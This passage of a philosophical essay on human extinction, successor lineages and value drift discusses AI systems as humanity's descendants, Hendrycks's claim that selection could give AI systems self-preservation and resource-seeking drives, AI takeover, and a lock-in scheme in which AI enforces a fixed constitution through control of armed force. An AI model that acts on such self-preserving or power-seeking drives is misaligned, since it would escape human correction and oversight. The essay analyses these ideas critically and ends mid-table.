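Finneron-Burns thinks living humans are still not enough for humanity to survive. A catastrophe might leave one man and one woman who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. A virus might take away everyone's ability to reason, leaving plenty of people but no more music or science. Or everyone might live a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. *Homo sapiens* exists in all these futures, but she concludes that humanity does not. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing".

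Finneron-Burns requires bodies in order to exclude machines. Uploads and conscious artificial minds might reason, make art and flourish for longer than we do, and she admits that requiring bodies needs a justification. She borrows an idea from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, that something can matter to us without mattering from the point of view of the universe. We feel kinship with our own kind, and it matters to us that humans are the ones who carry on. She accepts the consequence that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

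Sauchelli finds this unsatisfying, because a feeling of kinship does not by itself show that there is good reason to act on it. It is fair to ask for such a reason, and the whole case for partiality depends on whether there is one. The word "flourishing" in the definition causes another problem. If humanity ends when everyone is miserable, it returns when conditions improve, so a terrible century would be a gap in its existence. It would be more natural to say that humanity suffered through that century. Putting value into the definition also makes it too easy to show that humanity's end would be bad.

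The definitions disagree about nearly every future worth arguing over. In each row below, the beings described are the only candidates left.

| Who is left | *Homo sapiens* only | Organisms with H | Humans and descendants of comparable moral status | Earth-originating intelligent life | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Martians | ended | survives | survives | survives | unclear |
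| One couple, unable to rebuild | survives | survives | survives | survives | ended |
| People who can no longer reason | survives | survives | survives | doubtful | ended |
| People whose lives are all wretched | survives | survives | survives | survives | ended |
| Conscious, flourishing machines | ended | ended | survives | survives | ended |
| An unfeeling chess machine | ended | ended | ended | survives | ended |

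The entry for the Martians in the last column is unclear because it depends on whether their long-limbed bodies are still human. Finneron-Burns presumes that most people who study existential risk would see nothing especially bad in *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species, and takes this as a sign that the species itself is not what they care about.

### A group without a point of view

Parfit compared persons with nations, and his conclusion that no deep fact determines whether a person survives applies more easily to humanity. Many people feel that there must be a deep fact about whether they will wake up after an operation, but hardly anyone feels this about the survival of a species. Once we know who descended from whom, who taught whom, and how much each generation resembled the one before, there seems to be nothing left to discover about whether the Martians are humanity.

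His claim about what matters in survival is harder to apply to humanity. The patient awaiting division could ask whether she should dread Lefty's headaches as she dreads her own, but humanity has no experiences of its own to anticipate. Some groups do have something like a point of view. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation with settled procedures for forming judgements and acting on them can count as an agent, and a company can plan for its own survival. Humanity has no such procedures. The United Nations comes closest, but it consists of governments that often disagree.

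So when people speak of humanity's interest in surviving, they must mean the interests of individuals, or the value of what would be lost. Individuals may care about different links to those who come later. A grandmother may want her grandchildren to have children, while a mathematician may mainly want somebody to prove the theorems she could not. Parfit's conclusion partly applies to the mathematician, since she can get what she wants whether or not later mathematicians count as human. But it does not apply to everyone. A Welsh speaker who wants Welsh to last would not be content with another language that was just as rich, and a person may want humanity to last in the same way.

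The difference between connectedness and continuity does carry over to humanity. Finneron-Burns describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that earlier ones existed. Every child has parents, so the chain of descent is unbroken. Frick says that the species survives but that much of what we mean by humanity is lost. In Parfit's terms, there is continuity but almost no connectedness. Ten thousand years of ordinary history would involve more connectedness than Frick's case but less than a culture that forgets nothing.

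### Being an heir and being recognised as one

A population can continue an earlier one without anybody acknowledging it. When the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in 1991, Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations with little opposition. When Yugoslavia broke up soon afterwards, Serbia and Montenegro also claimed to continue the old state, but the General Assembly rejected the claim in 1992, and they joined as a new member in 2000. Other governments treated the two claimants differently, although both had broadly similar links to the past.

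*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) distinguishes mathematically between ways something can carry on or end. The motivating cases are artificial systems that developers retrain or copy, but Shkrob intends the framework for institutions and biological lineages too. It represents a history as a series of states joined by changes. After each change, whatever is supposed to carry on, such as a legal duty or a trait, may have no descendants, one, or several. It is "preserved" if it has exactly one at every step, "diluted" if it always has at least one and at some step has several, and "dead" if it ever has none. Once dead, it stays dead for the rest of that history, because there is nothing left for a later version to descend from.

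Shkrob then distinguishes four questions:

- Which continuations does the chosen description allow for at all?
- Which later items are compatible descendants of the earlier one, given the change that took place?
- Which of these does somebody recognise as continuing its identity?
- Which of them does the actual history bring about?

Suppose that a charter gives "humanity" a vote on an interplanetary council, and two colonies of copied minds descend from the last human town. Both colonies may exist and be compatible descendants, but recognising either as "humanity" is a separate decision. Shkrob proves that if the description contains a symmetry that swaps the two colonies, no rule based on the description alone can recognise one and exclude the other. It can only recognise both, exclude both or leave both undecided. The paper's example is the square root of −1. There are two roots, *i* and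 −*i*, and nothing in the algebra of real numbers makes either one "the" root, so mathematicians pick one.

People who insist on a single heir can describe the colonies in more detail until they find a difference, or adopt an outside rule, such as giving the vote to whichever colony registered first. They can also change the question, for instance by considering only one colony. None of these methods shows that the heir deserved to be chosen.

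The theorem has limited application to living populations because it requires an exact symmetry, and Earth and Mars would differ in many ways. The real dispute is then whether any of those differences should count. The framework leaves that question to its users, along with the earlier choice of what has to continue. It is most useful against a common error in arguments about successors, which is to show that machines would descend from us, through our designs and writings, and conclude that they would be humanity. Descent makes them eligible to count as humanity, but someone still has to decide to treat them that way, and that decision needs its own reasons.

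### Mattering without belonging

Sometimes the proposed reason is moral progress. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on animals, argued that human altruism began with relatives and neighbours and that reasoning has gradually widened it. Once people have to justify their conduct to others, "because he is my brother" is no longer enough, so they come to give weight to the interests of strangers, foreigners and eventually any creature that can suffer. If moral concern already extends to cows, it may seem mean to exclude conscious machines.

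But Singer's circle contains those whose interests count, and cows did not become part of humanity when people began to care how they were treated. Sauchelli makes the same point about artificial minds, which might deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity. Likewise, the victims of Finneron-Burns's virus would still matter morally and should be helped, even if she is right that humanity had ended.

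A person could agree that artificial minds are conscious, that mistreating them would be wrong, and that their happiness counts for as much as anyone's, and still consistently think that humanity would be over if only those minds were left. Ord's use of "humanity" makes this easy to miss, because under it any moral agent that we gave rise to is part of humanity.

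## Which lasts longer, a fixed group or a changing series

If the long-lived townspeople, the Mars settlers and the harbour machines all started today, which of them would still exist in a million years? The answer doesn't depend on whether the survivors count as "humanity". Many people would bet on whichever carriers can change, and their reasoning has four steps.

1. Any fixed form, such as a body, a species or a design of machine, has some chance of ending in each century.
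2. Conditions change, so a form that suits one age will sooner or later suit its surroundings badly.
3. A lineage can change along with its surroundings, because its members reproduce and their offspring vary.
4. A lineage can therefore outlast every form it passes through, so intelligence will last longest if successors carry it.

The popular version relies on examples. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, began filling the air with oxygen. The gas poisoned much of the life at the time but later made animals possible. Bronze replaced stone, iron replaced bronze, cars replaced horses, and phones replaced room-sized computers. Enthusiasts suggest that if better forms keep replacing older ones, artificial intelligence may be the next to do so.

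Even if every premise is true, the argument gives little support to machines in particular. The midwife's babies in the generations case are also successors, each born with about seventy new mutations and likely to form many new opinions. So the argument counts against the long-lived town, which has hardly any children, but it gives no reason to prefer one kind of successor to another, whether great-grandchildren, Martians or machines. A case for machines would also need evidence that they adapt better or die out less often.

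### Descendants in Darwin's sense

The economist Robin Hanson argues that machines belong in the human series. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he complained that people fear future AIs as they would an alien invasion, when such systems would be "literally our descendants". He added that natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants, even very strange ones.

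In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson told critics who thought this a silly metaphor that he meant "descendants" literally. Selection in its general form happens wherever things tend to cause later things that resemble them and share that tendency. The later things are descendants, whether or not DNA is involved. Culture evolves this way, and Hanson thinks it has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. If you teach a stranger's son to bake bread as you do, he becomes one of your cultural descendants.

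Under this definition, if you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants. Hanson accepts this but thinks them poor descendants, because they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. An avalanche lasts longer, and a computer virus that can alter its own copies might last longer still. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth helping inherit more of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants, and seem likely to spread in many kinds of future. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria, since they are already absorbing nearly everything in human culture that they can.

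Readers objected that biologists use "descendant" to mean offspring. They also pointed out that people care about children because of instinct and tradition, which give them no reason to care about software. One thought that minds so unlike ours might as well be alien invaders. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas evolve, criticizes the Quillette article for missing a basic distinction. The obvious distinction is between genes and ideas. A person's genes can die out while her ideas spread, as happened with the Shakers, who had no children.

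Hanson's broad definition is the useful one for a forecast, because anything that copies itself well enough will become common whatever biologists call it. His reassurance is less convincing, because he contrasts descendants with rivals who exist at the same time, and an AI running today is both. It uses land and electricity that its makers could use. Human heirs can also be rivals, as when Henry II of England spent his last summer at war with his own heir. Hanson's condition about harming other descendants also counts against the replacement case, because human children are descendants too.

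Machines also may not evolve in the way the argument requires. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this does not simply follow, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. At present developers decide which models to keep and copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate. Breeding has produced dogs such as pugs, which do well while people want them but would struggle to survive in the wild.

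### Three illustrative models

None of this gives any idea of how much longer a series would last. Three simple models do, though their numbers are only illustrative.

A single population with a constant hazard rate *h* has a chance of e^(−*hT*) of surviving to time *T*, and lasts 1/*h* on average. If *h* is one in a million per year, the average is a million years. The population has a 37% chance of lasting that long and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten million years.

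Ten such populations would last about 2.9 million years on average if their deaths were independent and none could be replaced. The first death would come after an average of 100,000 years, the second after another 111,000, and so on until the last survivor, which would last another million years on average. These waits add up to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/*h*. A hundred populations would last only about 5.2 million years, because each extra one adds less than the one before.

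Suppose instead that each population founds new ones at twice the rate at which populations die. Let *q* be the probability that one population and all its descendants eventually die out. The population dies before founding another with probability 1/3 and founds another first with probability 2/3. After a founding there are two populations, and both must die out along with their descendants. So *q* = 1/3 + (2/3)*q*², which gives *q* = 1/2. A series that starts with ten populations dies out with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so it lasts forever with probability about 99.9%. If populations founded new ones no faster than they died, the series would be certain to end.

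The series can last forever only if there is endless room. If there are only ten places to live, and founders settle any that are empty, the series must eventually end, but it lasts 234 million years on average. The last column below shows the results when a tenth of each population's hazard comes from causes that kill every population at once.

| Arrangement | Average duration if all risks are separate | Average duration if a tenth of the risk is shared |
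|---|---|---|
| One population | 1 million years | 1 million years |
| Ten, never replaced | 2.9 million years | 2.7 million years |
| Ten places, with new foundings | 234 million years | just under 10 million years |
| Twenty places, with new foundings | 111 billion years | just under 10 million years |

A shared cause of death with a rate of *c* per year limits the average survival time to 1/*c* years, however many populations there are and however fast they multiply. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on why people prefer benefits sooner rather than later, begins by observing that we will all die, but "we had better not all die on the same day". In its models, the prospect of death makes people impatient. Having children can offset some of the impatience that comes from individual mortality, but none that comes from the risk of extinction.

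Reproduction alone produces these enormous average durations, because a new population adds as much to the average whether it is an exact copy of its parent or an altered one. But whatever kills one exact copy tends to kill them all. The Gros Michel was the world's main export banana until the 1950s, when a soil fungus ruined plantation after plantation of genetically identical plants. Growers switched to the Cavendish, another clone, and a new strain of the fungus is now spreading through it. Variation helps a series last because what kills one population may spare another. Distance can partly do the same, since an asteroid that hit Earth would miss identical humans on Mars, though travelers might carry a virus there.

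A group that never changes its form can also last if its hazard falls fast enough. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) explain in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that when the hazard varies, *hT* in the survival formula becomes the average hazard multiplied by the time elapsed. Suppose the hazard starts at one in a million per year and halves every 500,000 years. It then adds up to 0.72 over all future time, so the group's chance of never dying out is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. A slower fall may not be enough. If the hazard halves only each time the group's age doubles, it adds up without limit and the group is bound to end.

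Intelligent agents can reduce the risks they face without changing their bodies. Around 1800, about four in ten children died before the age of five, compared with about one in twenty-five today. The rate fell because people learned about drains, vaccines and antibiotics, and evolution had almost nothing to do with it. Intelligent agents can often change their conditions in this way, whereas the successor argument assumes that a form must change when conditions do.

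### Fossils and hazard rates

Fossils provide estimates of hazard rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a high estimate for mammals of 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which implies that a species lasts about 560,000 years on average. Another estimate they cite, 0.4, implies 2.5 million years. The median hominin species, counting humans and their extinct relatives, lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

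In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how long groups such as genera and families had survived. He found that, among similar animals, old groups were about as likely to die out as young ones. This became known as the law of constant extinction. He thought this was because a species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving, so the species must keep adapting just to survive, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Later researchers have found exceptions, but a constant rate is still a fair approximation for many groups.

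If Van Valen was right, a lineage that has adapted for millions of years is no safer from extinction than it was before. Perhaps adaptation only keeps the risk from rising. This would count against the idea that lineages last because they keep getting better at surviving.

Life itself is the best evidence that a changing series lasts longer. More than 99% of all species that ever existed are extinct, yet life has lasted for over 3.5 billion years. This fits the founding model well, because species have split often enough to replace those that died out. But most extinct species probably left no descendant species at all. Although every surviving species has an unbroken series of ancestors, a species picked at random from the past would usually have no surviving descendants.

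Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high the yearly risk of natural human extinction could be before 200,000 years of survival became very unlikely. At a risk of one in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million. At one in 87,000, it is one in ten. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to one in 870,000. These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may be much lower. The bound for *Homo* is ten times lower only because the record is ten times longer, so it doesn't show that a changing series is ten times safer than a single species.

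Our own survival may be biased evidence. If humans had died out early, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so perhaps any species that calculates must find a long history behind it. The researchers tested this objection with models in which a species takes time to produce scientists. If extinction usually came within a thousand years, a few lucky species might still produce scientists, but most of those would do so quickly, and their scientists would see a short history. A long history is therefore still informative. In the simplest model, the bias never raises the bounds by more than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if early science is close to impossible, which the researchers find implausible, since some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

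The bounds do not cover dangers that our ancestors never faced. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. At those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the loosest bound. Spreading out offers little protection against such dangers. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment that people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Few natural events could do that, but new weapons might.

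The Doomsday Argument estimates humanity's future without fossil evidence. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* traces it to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter in the early 1980s and illustrates it with an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million. If you draw ball number 7, ten is by far the better bet. By the same reasoning, if you are roughly the sixty-billionth human, a total of 100 billion humans is more likely than a total of many trillions. Philosophers dispute whether people are enough like balls drawn at random. Even if they are, the argument predicts only that beings of your kind will stop being born fairly soon. This could be because everyone died, or because everyone's descendants changed too much to count as the same kind, for example after settling Mars.

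### Does intelligence help a lineage last?

Intelligence may alter the extinction risk of the lineage that carries it, perhaps for the worse. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that nobody has shown general intelligence to be good for long-term survival. Cyanobacteria have existed for roughly three billion years, and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Some sulphur bacteria have hardly changed in shape for 2.3 billion years. Klotz thinks such cases are hard to reconcile with the Red Queen hypothesis, and that stability may be a more reliable way to last than constant innovation.

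The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because they are a group of species, and none of the four alive today is close to 450 million years old. It would be fairer to compare them with mammals, a group that has lasted for over 200 million years. Horseshoe crabs are also a series of successors, though they have hardly changed. The example is therefore evidence that reproduction helps a group last, but it gives little support for variation, at least among animals whose surroundings stay much the same.

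Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid hit Earth 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species disappeared. The survivors tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and many lived in burrows or in water. Across mass extinctions, a wide geographic range most consistently helped groups survive. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammals' brains grew larger after the asteroid extinction. Klotz also cites research finding that living mammal species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have long pregnancies and small litters. A large brain may still help the individual, since birds with larger brains tend to have lower death rates.

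No animal alive 66 million years ago could foresee an asteroid impact, so the extinction that followed doesn't show whether a more intelligent species could have prevented it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. Klotz calls the idea that intelligence might prevent extinction the most compelling objection to the paper's argument. The reply is that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can save itself, and that humans seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them.

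According to Klotz, general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of its own species. That seems too strong. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen. A hard winter left 42, and the herd later died out. But its loss didn't affect reindeer elsewhere, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered disease could reach human populations almost everywhere. In the models' terms, intelligence lowers many of the separate risks but raises the shared one.

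Artificial successors might have the same problem. Klotz argues that even an AI with excellent values would have it, because the power to reshape the world exceeds the ability to foresee the results. If Klotz is right, greater intelligence alone would not lower the machines' hazard.

Klotz admits several limits to this case. Three hundred thousand years is too short to settle the question, and the ancient lineages we can observe are the ones that happened to survive. Culture can spread knowledge of a danger far faster than genes can spread a defence, and machines may differ from organisms in ways that matter. So the fossil record cannot show that intelligence is bad for survival, but it also doesn't support the expectation that ever cleverer successors will last ever longer.

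### Old forms that stayed

The oxygen example does not support what enthusiasts want it to show, because organisms that live without oxygen survived its rise. Nobody knows how much life the oxygen killed, since microbes leave few fossils, but these organisms still thrive in mud, in deep rock and in the human gut, where they outnumber the microbes that can use oxygen. Cyanobacteria are still common too. More than a billion years ago, a larger cell took one in without digesting it, and its descendants are the chloroplasts, the green bodies that carry out photosynthesis in leaves.

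Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks mergers of this kind explain most of the great steps in the history of life. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he uses biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's idea of a major evolutionary transition, in which units that once reproduced independently join into a larger whole and can afterwards reproduce only as part of it. The units divide the work, and the whole gains new ways to store and pass on information. The older forms usually persist elsewhere, as bacteria did after cells with nuclei appeared and solitary insects did after social ones appeared.

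Agüera y Arcas believes AI is another such transition, a partnership between people and machines rather than a takeover. He argues that AIs depend on farms, people and human culture even more than we do. He expects recognisable humans to exist in ten thousand years if we avoid disaster, though not in ten million. His forecast roughly matches the addition case turning into slow change.

Joining a larger whole is one way to last, but it can mean losing the ability to live independently. A typical chloroplast keeps about a hundred of the several thousand genes its free-living ancestors had, and it cannot survive outside the cell. Mergers also turn separate risks into shared ones. Agüera y Arcas gives the example of a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy most of the country's electrical equipment. This would not have been a catastrophe in 1924,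 when half of American homes had no electricity, but now it could cause mass death. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can live off the forest, would hardly notice. A merged civilisation would therefore be safer if some people remained outside it.

The other examples are weaker still. Bronze replaced stone because people chose it, not because it bred and pushed stone out. Horses are a more instructive case because they do breed. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and only about three million by 1960, because farmers with tractors stopped breeding them. The horse was never in danger as a species, but its numbers came to depend on what people wanted. If humans ended up in that position, how long they lasted would depend mostly on what the new agents valued and whether those values stayed the same.

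### How long the universe allows

The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years. Earth will probably lose its oceans within one or two billion years, long before the Sun swells into a red giant. Intelligent agents could respond by moving, shading Earth or widening its orbit. None of these requires a new kind of body, let alone a new population. But a billion years is hundreds of times as long as a mammal species usually lasts, so whoever moved would probably not look like us unless their ancestors had deliberately prevented their descendants from changing.

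Machines do have an advantage in travelling between stars, because they need no air or food and can switch themselves off on the way. In Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, the astronomer Avi Loeb predicts that AI systems could roam interstellar space and outlast the stars, although he also thinks that microbes or even crocodiles may survive better than intelligent species like ours. He offers no failure rate for the machines. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, may drift for billions of years, but their power supplies are nearly exhausted. A machine still thinking after a trillion years would have replaced every part many times over, so it too would be a changing series, at least of parts.

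Some disasters would reach even distant colonies. Physicists have wondered whether empty space is unstable, in which case a bubble of a different kind of space could form and spread at nearly the speed of light. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, puts the rate of cosmic catastrophes from outside at no more than about one per billion years. Spreading out would not help anyone in the bubble's path, but a hazard this rare would still leave about a billion years on average before it struck.

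The last stars will probably burn out in about 100 trillion years. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in "Time Without End" (1979) that life could continue even then. Thinking takes less energy at lower temperatures, so beings could cool down with the universe and think more and more slowly. Shedding waste heat would get harder as they cooled, so they would also have to hibernate for longer and longer periods. Dyson calculated that in this way a finite store of energy could support an infinite number of thoughts, and that a society as complex as ours would need no more energy than the Sun gives out in a day.

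Dyson assumed that the universe would keep cooling. In 1998 astronomers discovered that its expansion is accelerating, and in 2000 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that this would defeat his plan. If the acceleration continues at a constant rate, most matter will move permanently out of reach and space will never cool below a fixed temperature just above absolute zero. A being cannot stay colder than its surroundings forever, so it would eventually run out of energy or overheat. They also argued that the plan would fail even without acceleration, because quantum mechanics limits a system with finite energy and material to a finite number of distinct states for thinking. Dyson answered that this applied to digital minds but perhaps not to analogue ones. Recent measurements suggest that the acceleration may be weakening, so the question is not fully settled.

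If Krauss and Starkman are right, no carrier of intelligence can last forever, and successors could at best outlast present humanity. If Dyson is right, warm bodies would have to be replaced, because nothing at 37°C can live on so little energy. But the beings who hibernate at the end could in principle still be the residents of the long-lived town, if a person can survive such a great change of body.

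## Whether values and influence can be kept

The Puritans who founded Harvard College in 1636 wanted it to supply their churches with learned ministers. In 2021 its chaplains elected an atheist as their president. A population can evidently last for centuries without keeping its values or its influence. The Puritans lost theirs in two ways. Many of their descendants changed their minds, and in 1805 Harvard gave its chair of divinity to a Unitarian, who rejected the doctrine of the Trinity. Meanwhile, other people became more numerous. Irish Catholics moved to Boston in large numbers from the 1840s, and in 1884 the city elected an Irish-born mayor.

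The change of mind was value drift, a gradual change in what a person, population or institution cares about. The arrival of the Irish would have greatly reduced the Puritans' influence over Boston even if all their grandchildren had kept the faith.

### Small losses and small advantages

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation passes on 99% of what it received and nobody ever recovers the rest. The losses compound, and half is gone after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years at 25 years each. At 95%, half would be gone in 350 years. Keeping half for a million years would require each generation to pass on about 99.998%.

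People sometimes recover what earlier generations lost. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years, until enthusiasts in Palestine began raising children in it in the 1880s. They could do this because scribes had kept the texts.

Selection can remove a population's influence even if transmission is perfect. Suppose, again for illustration, that a group makes up 1% of a population and grows 1% a year faster than everyone else. The ratio of the group to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.01 each year, so the two are equal in size after ln 99 / ln 1.01 years, or about 460. After another 460 years, the old majority is down to 1% of the population. Nobody in the majority has to die early or convert for this to happen, and its numbers may even be rising.

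A group that grows faster than the rest of a population seldom does so for long enough to become the majority. The Amish, a Christian farming people with large families, grew from about 6,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today. Their annual growth rate has been roughly two percentage points higher than that of the rest of the United States. At that rate they would be the majority in about three hundred years, but hardly anyone expects this, because farmland would run short and more of the children might leave.

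In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson points out that selection favours things that persist and things that make their neighbours more like themselves, as well as things that reproduce. The Shakers, for example, relied on winning converts. Artificial minds might do all three, and copying a program takes far less time than raising a child.

### Parents and children

Surveys give some idea of how much one generation takes from another. In 1965 the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi interviewed 1,669 American high-school seniors from 97 schools and, separately, their parents. The correlation between parent and child on party allegiance was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Only about 7% of the students favored the major party opposite their parents'. The correlation was 0.34 on whether the federal government should help to integrate schools, and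 0.05 on whether people should be free to make speeches against religion.

A population's values can stay the same even when children's values only weakly resemble their parents'. If a million children of Democrats became Republicans and a million children of Republicans became Democrats, each party would have as many supporters as before. Measuring drift in a whole population requires asking people the same question for decades.

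Ronald Inglehart, another political scientist, began doing this in six West European countries in 1970. He asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He classed those who chose order and prices as materialists, and those who chose the other two as postmaterialists. Among people over 65, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one, while among the youngest adults the two groups were about equal. Later surveys found that each age group mostly kept its position as it grew older. As the oldest died, the overall ratio fell from about four to one in 1970 to roughly even by the early 2000s. Critics objected that people choose "fighting rising prices" more often when prices are rising, so their answers partly reflect the economy.

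Some changes have been larger and faster. In 1958, 4% of American adults told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021 94% did. Many people changed their minds during their lifetimes, so a population's values can drift even if its members are not replaced.

Polls probably exaggerate drift, because pollsters ask about what people dispute and not about what nearly everyone accepts, such as that parents should feed their children. Some values last for centuries, including ugly ones. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, with towns that had Jewish residents but no recorded massacre. Nearly six centuries later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were several times more likely in the towns where the massacres had happened. The link was weaker in towns with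 a history of long-distance trade.

Hanson believes that every past generation has lost control of the future to later ones with different values. If so, people who object to artificial intelligence because humanity would lose control are demanding something that no generation has ever had. The surveys cover less than a century, so they cannot establish a claim about all of history, but it is hard to think of a clear exception. It is doubtful, though, how much we can infer about machines from this pattern. Past successors all had human bodies and human childhoods, which limited how much their values could change, and machines might not share that limit. A Roman senator, for example, would be baffled by modern views on slavery but would understand jealousy, grief and the wish to be admired.

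### Capable agents without the traits we value

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom described how bad the result of selection could be. He argued that evolution favours whatever leaves the most copies under current conditions, and that conditions may change. Evolution may therefore not tend towards richer and more complex minds, although people often assume that it does because it has produced some.

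He gave two scenarios. In one, people have copied their minds into computers and can buy mental skills as a firm buys accounting. An upload that pays a specialist program to do its arithmetic outcompetes one that does its own. It then pays for planning, and later for judgement. Eventually the economy may consist of specialised programs that are highly competent together, although none of them is conscious. In the other scenario, agents who spend time on love, jokes, music and games compete with agents who only work and reproduce. Humans may have evolved some of their playfulness as a hard-to-fake advertisement of health and intelligence. If buyers and partners could check quality more easily, perhaps by inspecting an agent's code, play would become a waste of resources. Intelligence would endure in both scenarios, but without the things that make most people want it to endure.

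How quickly this happened would depend on how much the valued traits slowed growth. If enjoying music slows an agent's growth by 1% a year, music lovers in the earlier model would fall from 99% of the population to half in 460 years. If it slows growth by one part in a million a year, the same fall would take 4.6 million years. In a 2012 blog post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that valued traits could slow growth by almost nothing in agents who plan far ahead. Whatever their final goals, such agents all have reason to expand first and enjoy themselves later, so those who want a galaxy full of happy people can expand as fast as those who don't.

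Bostrom thought the dependable remedy was what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, as long as it could tax or forbid the strategies that were driving out the good ones. Both his remedy and Shulman's patient expansion require values to stay the same for a very long time, which nobody has ever achieved.

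### How values might stop changing

Value drift might also end. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for this in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly all the mental work humans can. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in once its long-run outcome is far less uncertain than before. A locked-in society can therefore still change, for example by going through endless booms and slumps.

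The philosopher William MacAskill retells their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He starts with rulers who want a constitution to last forever and describes a four-part mechanism.

1. Stored goals. The rulers build an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal. They then store the AI itself, so that later generations inherit a judge as well as a text.
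2. Error correction. They keep copies in many places and repair any copy that differs from the majority.
3. Enforcement. The AI commands the police and army, or every armed robot is built to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
4. No outside rival. The rulers govern the whole world, or nobody else is strong enough to overthrow the arrangement. Two states could also bind themselves by a treaty, if each could verify that the other's armed machines would obey it.

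Error correction is the clearest improvement on human transmission. Suppose each copy of a stored item has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between checks. With three copies, a majority vote fails only if at least two are corrupted, which has a chance of about three in a million. With eleven copies, the chance is below one in a quadrillion. This works only if the errors are independent. A flaw in the original design would be in all eleven copies, so the vote would preserve it.

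As far as anyone can tell, today's AI systems don't store their goals separately from the rest of the system, so the goals can't be preserved just by copying a file, and they might change as a system keeps learning. The proposed safeguard is to reload the original AI now and then to examine its working descendants. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. But the ghosts would have to learn about the internet before they could rule on it, and an AI reloaded after a million years would likewise have to learn about the world it was judging, perhaps from the systems it was examining. Learning enough to judge well might change its goals too.

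Using machines for enforcement removes a check that has often mattered, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. Obedient machines would have attacked, but their builders would first have to make them reliably obedient, and nobody yet knows how to give a very capable system exactly the goal its makers intend.

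### From ten years to a million

MacAskill argues that even human extinction would mostly change who occupies this part of the universe, in reply to people who think that only extinction would have lasting effects on the far future. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. So anyone who fears an AI takeover because of its effects on the far future already believes that an event this century could make civilisation permanently better or worse.

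Hardly anything in history has stayed the same, which is an obvious objection to the idea that values and influence can be kept. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always comes to rest. Friction stops the wheel, so the comparison helps only if something similar is slowing history down, and he suggests several things that might be.

| Mechanism | What it needs | How it might fail |
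|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced institutions | Machines that keep a chosen goal, and control of armed force | Goals shift as the machines learn, or every copy has the same flaw |
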